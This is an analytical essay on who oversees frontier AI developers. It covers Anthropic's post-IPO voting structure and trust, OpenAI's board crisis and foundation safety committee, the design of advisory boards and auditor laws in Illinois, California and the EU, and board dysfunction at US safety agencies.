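Anthropic sent US regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026 and filed the public version on 26 October. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion, a record for a first public sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

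The offering came with a new set of voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
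| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust chooses four directors, and stockholders elect the other three in a general vote. Public investors can vote for these three, but the founders' company, Founder LLC, casts 50.1% of the vote through its single Class F share, so it can decide who fills all three seats.

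A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four founders can direct 50.1% of the votes even if the other three object. The founders also own ordinary shares, which gave each of them about 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express. If all seven agree, they control about 61% of the vote.

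The founders and the trust can each block some of the other's plans. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, usually requires both the board and the stockholders to approve a merger. The trust's directors could therefore refuse to sell Anthropic to a company with a poor safety record even if the founders wanted to, and the founders could vote down a sale that those directors supported.

The two sides are less evenly matched in a dispute over the trust itself. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The employees mostly work for the founders and often own shares. So if the trust picked directors to slow the company down, the people who would lose most from the delay could overrule it, although many employees joined because they care about safety.

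Anthropic argues that its seven founders should have control because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Straits Times contrasted the arrangement with SpaceX's share offering, which concentrated power in Elon Musk, whereas Dario Amodei has only one vote in seven. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces what they could personally gain from a reckless decision. Those are reasonable points in their favour, but each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, so even the remaining 20% is worth about $4 billion.

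Critics worry about how few people hold this power. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, accepted that founder control could protect long-term research from investors who want quick profits, but objected that a small group's judgement may shape Claude for years. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure makes it harder for stockholders to vote directors out, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make the company's AI safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well mean it, but the trust is meant to protect the public if he changes his mind or someone else takes his job.

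The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can hold shares. Hastings held 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price, and a charitable fund he set up was interested in buying up to $300 million more, Financial Express reported. Liddell also had a proposed purchase of $3 million. Companies often pay directors in shares to align their interests with those of investors. At Anthropic, this partly defeats the purpose of having trustees with no stake. The trust could ask its directors to accept a cash salary and hold no shares.

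According to KSL.com, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each with a three-year term, once most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended. On a board of seven, a hostile buyer who won every available election would need two years to replace a majority. The trust can act faster because it can remove its own directors. Without the founders' vote, the trust would have fewer rivals for control of the company, which makes the unpublished rules for choosing and removing trustees more important.

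Anthropic is also exempt from a Nasdaq rule that requires independent directors to handle nominations to the board. The exemption is for companies with a controlling stockholder, and Anthropic qualifies because the independent trust elects most of its directors. The company used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee, where she helps choose candidates for the board.

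### How OpenAI's board lost its fight with Sam Altman

Neither company's rules show how much power a board has when the staff turn against it. OpenAI's directors tested this on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had lost their confidence. They had a clear legal right to remove him. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, a non-profit controlled the company, and the directors had no duty to increase investors' profits.

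The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman could not make their decision last. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capital firms and OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered jobs to those who did. Many employees held equity in OpenAI, which investors valued at over $80 billion, and that value would have collapsed if everyone had left. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

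After dismissing a chief executive, a board still has to run the company. If nearly everyone who knows how to build and operate its models leaves for a competitor, the directors control very little, and the public may be no safer. If OpenAI's staff had left for Microsoft, development of the models would have continued there under managers whom OpenAI's directors could not remove.

Staff pressure is not always bad for safety, however. The employees may have sincerely thought that the board had made a terrible mistake, and the directors gave them little explanation that might have changed their minds. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm's review of the dismissal. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

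The directors might have done better with more preparation. Before dismissing a chief executive, a board could choose a successor whom the staff respect and write down its reasons in a form it can publish. It could also speak privately to senior researchers as soon as the vote is over, and arrange for employees' equity to keep some of its value during a pause. These steps make a mass resignation less likely, though they don't guarantee success.

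Anthropic's customers and investors immediately asked whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's top lawyer, told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

Hadfield's view seems more convincing now that the trust elects a majority of the board. The trust can't dismiss Amodei, but it can replace its four directors with people who will. If the other three directors opposed the dismissal, all four would have to vote for it. Having to replace directors first gives the company time to talk the trustees out of a rash decision, but it also gives the founders and employees time to organise against a sound one.

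Amazon and Google owned no voting shares in Anthropic, TIME reported in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post, so neither could vote a director out. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal either, but it had leverage through money, computing power and a credible offer to hire OpenAI's staff. By the time of the listing, Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, The Tech Portal reported, so they would have a strong reason to step in.

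Going public may also have changed the employees' position. Employees whose shares are still locked up have a reason to resist a dismissal, because they could lose a lot of money if it makes the share price fall. Those who have already sold enough to retire have less to fear from a pause in development, but they can also afford to resign in protest.

### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

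OpenAI's non-profit kept formal control of the company after Altman's return. OpenAI proposed ending that control in late 2024 but dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered. Both officials can sue a charity that misuses its assets. In October 2025 they allowed OpenAI to reorganise, subject to conditions.

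Under those terms, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. Anthropic's trust has less power, since the founders' vote decides three of Anthropic's seven seats. But the foundation also received about a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares, so, unlike Anthropic's trust, it gains money for charity if the company grows.

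The OpenAI foundation's directors choose their own successors and can vote out a colleague, as they did when they removed Altman from the board in 2023. After the reorganisation, almost all of them were also directors of the company. This overlap lets them learn about the company's problems at its board meetings, but it also means that they would usually have to act against a colleague, or themselves, to remove a company director for putting profit ahead of safety. At Anthropic, the trustees and the company's directors are different people, so the trustees can judge the board's work from outside it.

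OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is meant to be the strictest check. The company created it in May 2024, the month two leaders of its safety work resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", TIME reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged the criticism and promised to do more. He was initially a member of the committee, so he had a part in reviewing his own decisions.

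OpenAI removed Sam Altman from its Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 but stayed on the board; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. The membership may have changed since then.

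The attorneys general made the committee more independent and gave it a stronger legal basis. It belongs to the foundation rather than the company, and it can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair must not be a director of the company but may attend the company's board meetings as an observer. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' profits.

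The power to halt a release gives the committee more direct control over a model than Anthropic's trustees have. But keeping only the chair off the company's board is a modest safeguard. If the other three members all sit on both boards, they could outvote the chair on whether to halt a release they had planned for as company directors. A better rule would require most of the committee, including the chair, to have no seat on the company's board.

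Outsiders also need to know when the committee acts. If it privately asks for another month of tests, the public sees only a later release. Each year, the committee could publish how many releases it reviewed, how many it delayed and how often its members disagreed, while withholding technical details that might help an attacker.

OpenAI's arrangement has outside enforcers, the attorneys general, and Anthropic's does not. If the foundation stopped overseeing the company, either official could investigate and go to court. According to the lawyers, Anthropic and its long-standing stockholders can enforce its trust, but they would usually be the ones the trustees were trying to restrain. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, which gives the public an indirect say. However, neither office was set up to judge AI models, and each has many other cases, so they are more likely to notice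 an openly broken promise than to notice that a committee reviews every release and never objects.

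## Choosing AI company advisory boards and independent auditors

Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation can replace a company's directors. Most outsiders who check AI companies have much less power. Some sit on advisory boards, which a company sets up and can usually close. Others are auditors or evaluators, who examine a company's safety work and report on it. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors, and six large companies promised the White House that they would use such auditors. In most of these arrangements, the company still picks the people who check it.

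### Choosing an advisory board

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices an AI company faces when it creates a board to promote ethical behaviour. They focused mainly on boards that could reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They drew on a handful of existing boards and research on related subjects, and did not test whether any design makes a company safer.

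A company first has to decide who will pick the board's initial members. Its directors can pick them, as they did at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, or it can set up a formation committee, as Meta did for its Oversight Board. Schuett and colleagues leaned towards a committee because the job takes time and expertise, and a bad initial choice can destroy the board. The company usually chooses the committee too, but it could make the result more independent by letting a university or a scientific academy fill some of the committee's seats.

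Schuett and colleagues thought a board would be more independent if it chose its own new members, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. But members may choose people who think like them, as with Anthropic's trust. Meta's board partly addresses this by letting the public suggest candidates, though the public has no say in which ones the board picks.

Google's board had eight members, Axon's 11, Microsoft's internal committee 20 and Meta's 22. A larger board can handle more cases and include a wider range of people, while a smaller one reaches agreement more easily. Conflicts of interest matter more on a small board, because one compromised member has an eighth of the votes on a board of eight but less than a twentieth on a board of 22.

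According to the paper, most boards need technical, ethical and legal expertise. Members from varied backgrounds are more likely to spot an overlooked risk. Senior people are especially useful on a board that can only advise, because executives are more likely to listen to them, but they are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. A company could recruit a few senior members and pay for staff to read the test results. Axon's board had similar help from the Policing Project, an outside organisation that did research and drafted the board's reports.

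How much time members need depends on their job. Axon's board held two official meetings a year, which may be enough to comment on a company's general plans but is far too little to review each new AI model before release. A member who works two hours a week has about 100 hours a year. If the company releases ten models or major updates in that year, the member can spend at most ten hours on each, even with no other board work.

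Board members' pay should reflect their work. Axon paid its board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, so a member who went to both official meetings earned $15,000. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earned six-figure salaries for part-time work. Schuett and colleagues warned that a company can use direct funding to influence a board. They preferred an indirect arrangement, such as a trust funded several years in advance.

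They also proposed strict limits on removing members. Removal should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's charter or code of conduct. Members should never be removed for a substantive decision, even if they vote against every release or approve every one. If the charter does not require members to attend meetings and read the briefing papers, a member who does neither may not have breached it.

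### The boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Google announced an outside AI council in 2019 and closed it a week later. The council had eight members and planned to meet four times a year. Employees petitioned for the removal of two controversial appointees. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. Schuett and colleagues used the case to show how much the first appointments matter.

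Google might have avoided the dispute by asking employees and outside groups about the candidates before announcing them. But it could still have closed the council whenever it liked, and limits on removing individual members give little protection if a company can remove them all at once. A company that wants a credible board could sign a contract to fund it for at least three years and agree to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early.

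Axon's board lasted three years. In June 2022, the company announced plans to develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools without consulting the board. Nine members resigned in a joint statement cited by Schuett and colleagues, who give the board's size as 11.

Mass resignation draws attention to a dispute, but members can do it only once, and it removes the company's strongest critics from the board. Later that year Axon set up a new advisory council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. The members who resigned would have been in a stronger position with a written right to review certain products before any announcement and to publish their objections. Axon could still have ignored the objections, but the public would have known about them.

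Meta's Oversight Board has the strongest legal structure of the three. It decides whether individual posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram, so it is not a safety board in the usual sense, but its structure could suit one. As Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023, Meta funded a trust, which funded a separate company that contracted with the members. Meta paid several years in advance, and the board had a budget of $20 million a year. Its decisions on posts were binding on Meta.

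A committee of the board proposed new members and recommended whether to renew or remove existing ones. Members could serve up to three three-year terms, and those who hoped for another term had to satisfy their colleagues rather than Meta's executives. Meta still had some influence because it appointed the trustees, who appointed the members and managed the separate company. It could also decline to renew the funding, so the board, like the Prince William Sound council, had a reason to be cautious when its funding was due for renewal.

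Few AI companies are likely to give a safety board this much power voluntarily, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledged. A company loses very little money when a board overrules it on a Facebook post, but delaying a new AI model by three months could cost it billions of dollars. Meta's willingness to accept binding decisions about posts is therefore weak evidence that a company would accept binding decisions about model releases.

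### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, was the first US law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The audits start in 2028.

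The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, but the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an Illinois General Assembly bill, prohibits either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. The audit report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

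The bill doesn't define a financial interest. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but it is less clear whether a firm that earns $1 million from the audit and $10 million from advising the developer on something else would. The audit section also has no rule on dismissal, so a developer could apparently replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year without explaining why.

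The auditor checks only whether a developer has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself and met the law's other requirements, so a company with weak rules could pass. For example, a developer might promise to test each model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, but set the danger threshold far too high. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran the tests and that the model stayed below the threshold, even though the model might still be dangerous.

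Auditors may see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though the developer can make them read on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version, according to DLA Piper (2026). The state therefore relies on the developer to decide, at least initially, which findings are too sensitive to show it. Letting a few officials read the full report on the developer's premises would end that reliance and keep the secrets safe.

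The audit is binding, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The share is even smaller for larger developers, so the published report may influence them more than the fine.

Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence from the developers. A shortage should make auditors more independent, because they can charge more and afford to lose a client. But if only two or three firms can do the work, each will depend on the same few developers for most of its income.

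### California's two laws

In September 2026 California took a different approach. One law provides for approving expert auditors and another for registering auditors generally, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will decide which auditors qualify, based on their expertise and independence. The agency has until January 2028 to set the application requirements. A developer that wants an assessment chooses the organisation and may pay it market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

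The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, taking into account matters such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The state can therefore act against a bad auditor even if its clients are satisfied. This is the law's most useful feature, since a developer may be happy with an auditor that misses problems.

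Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to take part. The state attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year periods. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

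Dropping the presumption will probably lead fewer developers to seek an assessment, but it also makes a lenient assessor less valuable. If certification protected developers from large damages claims, they would have a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have a reason to compete by lowering their standards.

The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must pay a fee and describe their methods and qualifications. Registration does not mean that the state has tested their competence, and the register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse them.

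The independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not check their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety tests cannot audit them. Anyone who had a major role at the developer in the subject being audited within the past 12 months may not work on the audit. Auditors also may not seek a job at the developer during the audit.

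An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from joining a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law has no cooling-off period after an audit. That may make recruitment easier in a field with few experts, but a six-month wait would have been a reasonable compromise.

Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditing firms may not punish employees who do so. The state can remove an auditor from the register for a violation, but it must first explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Licensed accountants who meet their profession's standards are exempt from some of the rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

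### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page agreement is voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Each company promises to have internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work.

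The accord wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee, but does not define independence. Each company designates its own committee. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, and nothing in the accord limits its power to dismiss one. The companies will also help decide what counts as a good audit, because they will meet to agree on standards.

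To make the auditor more independent of management, a company could let the committee that will receive the auditor's reports also hire the auditor, set the fee and approve any dismissal. The chief executive could not then quietly replace an auditor who found a serious fault. This would work only if the directors on the committee were willing to disagree with the chief executive, so their selection also matters.

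Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. This is a good question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance services and might win business if companies had to use accredited auditors. The accord has no equivalent of California's power to remove an auditor from a register.

Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a company instead of visiting once a year. An embedded evaluator could see a safety test fail and ask about it the next day, while an annual auditor might see only a polished summary months later. But evaluators who work alongside staff may come to adopt their views. Rotating evaluators every year or two would reduce this risk, though each new one would need time to learn the company's systems.

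No US law requires a company to accept embedded evaluators or specifies who chooses them, who pays them and who can remove them. Each company and its evaluators settle these terms by agreement. A convincing agreement would let the evaluators' own organisation choose them and allow the company to exclude someone only for a stated reason, such as a security breach. It would also let the evaluators tell a regulator if the company cut off their access.

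| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | No rule in the audit section | Yes, from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developer, from organisations the state has designated | Developer may pay | State can suspend or end the designation | Hiring one is voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Client, from registered auditors | Usually the client | State can remove an auditor from the register | On auditors, from 2029 |
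| White House accord | Company | Company, in practice | No stated rule | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Not required by law |

### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides for a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, selects the members for their scientific or technical expertise. In 2025 it advertised for 60 experts to serve renewable two-year terms.

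Panel members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, must publish a declaration of their interests, and may not take instructions from anyone. The independence rule is stricter than the one at Diablo Canyon, where a member of the safety committee can work for a different nuclear company. Because the rule excludes anyone currently employed by an AI developer, the panel will probably rely heavily on academics and people who have left the industry.

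The panel can send a formal warning, called a qualified alert, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The panel may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, including by demanding documents and testing the model.

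The Act allows the Commission to act on the panel's alerts but does not oblige it to. The panel also cannot demand information from a developer and has to ask the Commission to do so. If the Commission were reluctant to confront a developer, the panel might struggle to gather the evidence that would persuade the Commission to act. Still, a developer that dislikes an alert cannot dismiss the experts who wrote it or cut their pay.

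### Making auditors less dependent on their clients

A developer that chooses its own auditor can weaken the audit even if every candidate is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and three auditors each have an independent 80% chance of reporting it. If the state assigns one of them at random, the chance of missing the fault is 20%. If the developer can tell in advance how each would judge the fault and picks the most lenient, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With five auditors to choose from, it is about 67%. Real developers cannot predict an auditor's findings this well, but published reports will gradually show them which firms are strict.

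The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the developer assign the auditor. A state could keep a list of qualified firms, much as California plans to do under SB 813, and choose one for each developer. The developer could object to a firm because it has a conflict of interest, but not because it is known to be strict.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) supports this idea with an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, the factories chose and paid the auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers made three changes together: they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to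 report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment does not show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to recheck than the safety of an AI model. An inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Regulators could still have a second team repeat a sample of each auditor's tests, which would at least catch invented or careless results.

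A central fund would also solve the payment problem. Illinois already plans to charge large developers a fee to pay for administering its law, according to Latham & Watkins. The state could add the cost of the audits to that fee and pay the auditors itself. The developers would still provide the money, but no single developer could withhold it after a critical report.

The dismissal of auditors needs a separate rule. An auditor could serve a fixed three-year term, and the developer could end the contract early only for a stated reason, such as a leak of confidential information. US public companies already have to disclose a change of financial auditor, and the departing auditor can say whether it agrees with the company's account of the change. A similar rule for AI auditors would cost little and would make it harder for a developer to quietly replace a strict auditor.

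Advisory boards need oversight as well. Schuett and colleagues suggested that a central organisation could oversee the ethics boards of several AI companies. It could publish each board's attendance record and check whether the company had consulted the board as promised. The organisation would face the same question of who picks and pays its members, and if AI companies controlled it jointly, they might all prefer it to be lenient.

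The shortage of qualified people limits all these remedies. If only three firms can audit an advanced AI model and two of them have recently advised its developer, only one is eligible and the assignment can't be random. A state could begin by funding a small team of its own evaluators to repeat some of the auditors' tests and take over an audit if no independent firm is available.

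## Recognising a dysfunctional board and acting short of removal

A well-chosen board can still break down. This happened in the US between 2010 and 2018 at the NRC, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). Each time, people disagreed about whether the problem was misconduct or an honest dispute about safety. The difference matters because most steps that can correct an obstructive member can also silence one who merely disagrees.

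### Telling dysfunction from dissent

In early 2012, NRC chairman Gregory Jaczko cast the only vote against a licence for new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, according to the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights' *Congressman Markey attacks NRC Inspector General; expect its Jaczko report within days*. His four colleagues had already accused him of ordering staff to withhold information from them. Withholding information is dysfunction because it stops other members from making up their own minds, whereas his open vote against the majority was dissent.

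A useful test of a member's conduct is to imagine that the member held the opposite view about safety. If a chairman who wanted faster licensing had removed inconvenient advice from staff papers, Jaczko's supporters would probably have been outraged. Removing the advice is therefore a fault whatever the chairman believes. Members on either side can cast the only dissenting vote without being at fault.

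Another useful test is whether the conduct prevents anyone else from working. A member who writes long dissents and keeps requesting data may exhaust everybody, but colleagues can still call a vote and win it. They can't do that if the member blocks the vote, hides the papers or drives out the staff who write them. The conduct also has to persist to count as dysfunction, because most people occasionally lose their temper at work.

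Being in the majority proves nothing. Four members who keep papers from a fifth are as dysfunctional as one who keeps papers from four.

### Signs that outsiders can check

Accusations of bullying often come down to one person's word against another's. Some signs leave records, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overdue reports | Publication dates and the board's own deadlines | Empty seats or a small budget |
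| Votes not held | Voting records, including abstentions and withdrawn votes | Members are waiting for evidence |
| Altered staff advice | Drafts and the versions members received | Ordinary editing |
| Low morale | Annual staff surveys | An unpopular but necessary reform |
| Departures | Resignation letters and exit interviews | Retirement or better pay elsewhere |
| Inspector general findings | Published reports and the member's reply | A complaint with a political motive |

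Staff surveys are more useful for judging leadership at small agencies. In *Statement of NRC Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko on the Report* (2012), Jaczko pointed out that the NRC had consistently ranked among the best places to work in the federal government while he ran it. But the NRC had about 4,000 employees, most of whom would rarely have met him. At the CSB, which had about 50, a bad survey is much more likely to reflect its leaders.

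Before any dispute begins, a board should decide which signs of dysfunction it will track. Otherwise, a majority that wants to remove a dissenter can search the records for whichever sign looks worst. The board could, for example, publish a list of every vote still open after its deadline.

### Gregory Jaczko at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Jaczko had been a commissioner since 2005, and President Obama made him chairman in 2009. The first big dispute concerned Yucca Mountain, a planned nuclear waste store in Nevada that the Obama administration wanted to abandon. In March 2010 the Department of Energy asked to withdraw its licence application, but an NRC licensing panel refused. That October, while the commissioners were still reviewing the panel's decision, Jaczko told staff to stop work on their safety evaluation of the site.

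The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, interviewed 39 people during a seven-month investigation. His June 2011 testimony to Congress appears in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The NRC Inspector General Report on the NRC Chairman's Unilateral Decision* (2012). Bell had found nothing illegal, and Jaczko's power over the budget covered the order to stop work. But Jaczko had not been forthcoming with his colleagues. He gave three of them varying amounts of information about his plan, and they thought the safety evaluation would continue.

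The commissioners' vote on the licensing panel's decision had also stalled. Their rules allowed ten business days for voting. Four voted in August and September 2010, and one abstained. Jaczko withdrew his vote and cast another on 29 October, but there was still no final decision the following June. John Shimkus, the Republican who chaired the hearing, blamed Jaczko alone. Bell described a wider problem, in which the commissioners did not consistently enforce their voting rules and by custom waited until everyone had agreed to the final order. That custom let a single member hold up a decision indefinitely without voting against it.

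On 13 October 2011 the other four commissioners, two from each party, wrote to William Daley, the White House chief of staff, to complain about Jaczko. In the letter, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2011) marked as not for public disclosure, they accused him of bullying senior staff, ordering them to withhold or change advice, and ignoring the commission's majority. They also accused him of trying to stop the reactor safeguards committee from reviewing parts of the NRC's work on the Fukushima disaster. A memo to Jaczko gave examples, including that he had stormed out of a planning meeting while a colleague was speaking. CBS News reported that the four did not ask for his resignation.

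The accusation about staff advice is the easiest to check. NRC staff write papers with analysis and recommendations for the commissioners to vote on. In July 2011 Jaczko had staff withdraw a paper on the lessons of Fukushima and remove the views of the NRC's two most senior staff. He told an official to change the recommendation in a second paper and at first told staff to stop preparing a third, according to a 2012 report by Bell quoted in Atomic Insights' *President Carter’s opinion of whether Jaczko exceeded authorities granted by Reorganization Act*.

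A commissioner could bring any policy matter to a vote by persuading a majority to take it up. That right is worth little to someone who doesn't know the matter exists. Senators had discussed this flaw in 1980, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *A Crisis of Leadership* (2011), a report by the committee's Republican staff. In this case, the commissioners did eventually get to consider the views that Jaczko had ordered removed from the Fukushima paper, according to another post, Atomic Insights' *Why was Jaczko asked to resign?*

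Jaczko's defenders thought the complaint was really about policy. CounterPunch's *The Plot to Oust America's Nuclear Watchdog* (2011) argued that the nuclear industry wanted him out. Congressman Ed Markey's office (2011) published a report reflecting his concern that the commission was too slow to adopt safety measures after Fukushima. Jaczko had once worked for Markey. The Las Vegas Sun reported that Daley told Congress that Jaczko had acted within his legal authority and that the disputes had not impaired the NRC's work. Even the chief of staff to one of the four complaining commissioners told House investigators that she had no evidence that safety had suffered so far.

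Jaczko announced in May 2012 that he would resign once the Senate confirmed a successor. Bell's second report, published on 26 June, listed at least 15 occasions on which senior employees or commissioners had found Jaczko intimidating or bullying, the Associated Press (2012) reported, though nobody interviewed said they would hesitate to bring him a safety concern. Bell also found that Jaczko's testimony to Congress had differed in five areas from what senior officials told investigators, according to World Nuclear News' *Jaczko probe concludes*. Bell cleared Jaczko of exceeding his authority during the Fukushima crisis. Jaczko replied that the report supported his view that there had been "no wrongdoing", and he faced no disciplinary action.

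The evidence partly supports both sides. Jaczko was wrong to alter staff advice and brief colleagues selectively, whatever his motives, and the findings on both are detailed. His push for faster safety reforms and his vote on Vogtle were legitimate. His departure ended his management of the NRC, but it also ended his dissent within the commission.

### Rafael Moure-Eraso at the Chemical Safety Board

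At the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the chair was in the minority. Beth Rosenberg, an expert on workers' health, joined the board in January 2013 after its chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, one of her former professors, asked her to apply. She described what followed in "Seventeen Months on the Chemical Safety Board" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2016).

The board was investigating an August 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. The fire sent more than 15,000 people to hospital with breathing and eye problems. In the ten years before the fire, Chevron's employees and experts had told the refinery's managers at least six times to inspect the pipes for corrosion. All three board members wanted to know why the managers had not done so, but the staff's first report instead explained in detail how the pipe had corroded. Rosenberg wrote that Moure-Eraso had given up control of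 investigations to the managing director, who trained the staff to ignore the board.

A second report, in January 2014, recommended that California adopt the "safety case" system, under which a company must convince a regulator that its plant is safe before it may operate. Rosenberg feared that this would fail without a well-funded regulator, and she disliked that safety cases are not public. She and another member, a majority of the three-member board, voted to postpone the report. They then proposed an expert panel, a National Academy of Sciences study and a conference, but the agency's leaders rejected all three proposals. Moure-Eraso emailed the whole agency accusing the two members of siding with industry, although the safety leaders of the national steelworkers' union also opposed the recommendation.

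Supporting the safety case system was reasonable, since Britain, Norway and Australia use it. If Moure-Eraso had arranged an open debate and lost, he would have been an ordinary dissenter. The dysfunction was his use of control over the staff to get around a vote. The report was still on the CSB's website in May 2016, though the board had never approved it.

The CSB showed several of the signs in the table. It had a backlog of investigations and no plan to clear it, and its staff morale in the 2014 federal survey was the lowest on record. Employees were leaving for other agencies. The managing director had told staff not to communicate with board members without his knowledge, and some were so nervous that Rosenberg met them outside the office or in the ladies' room.

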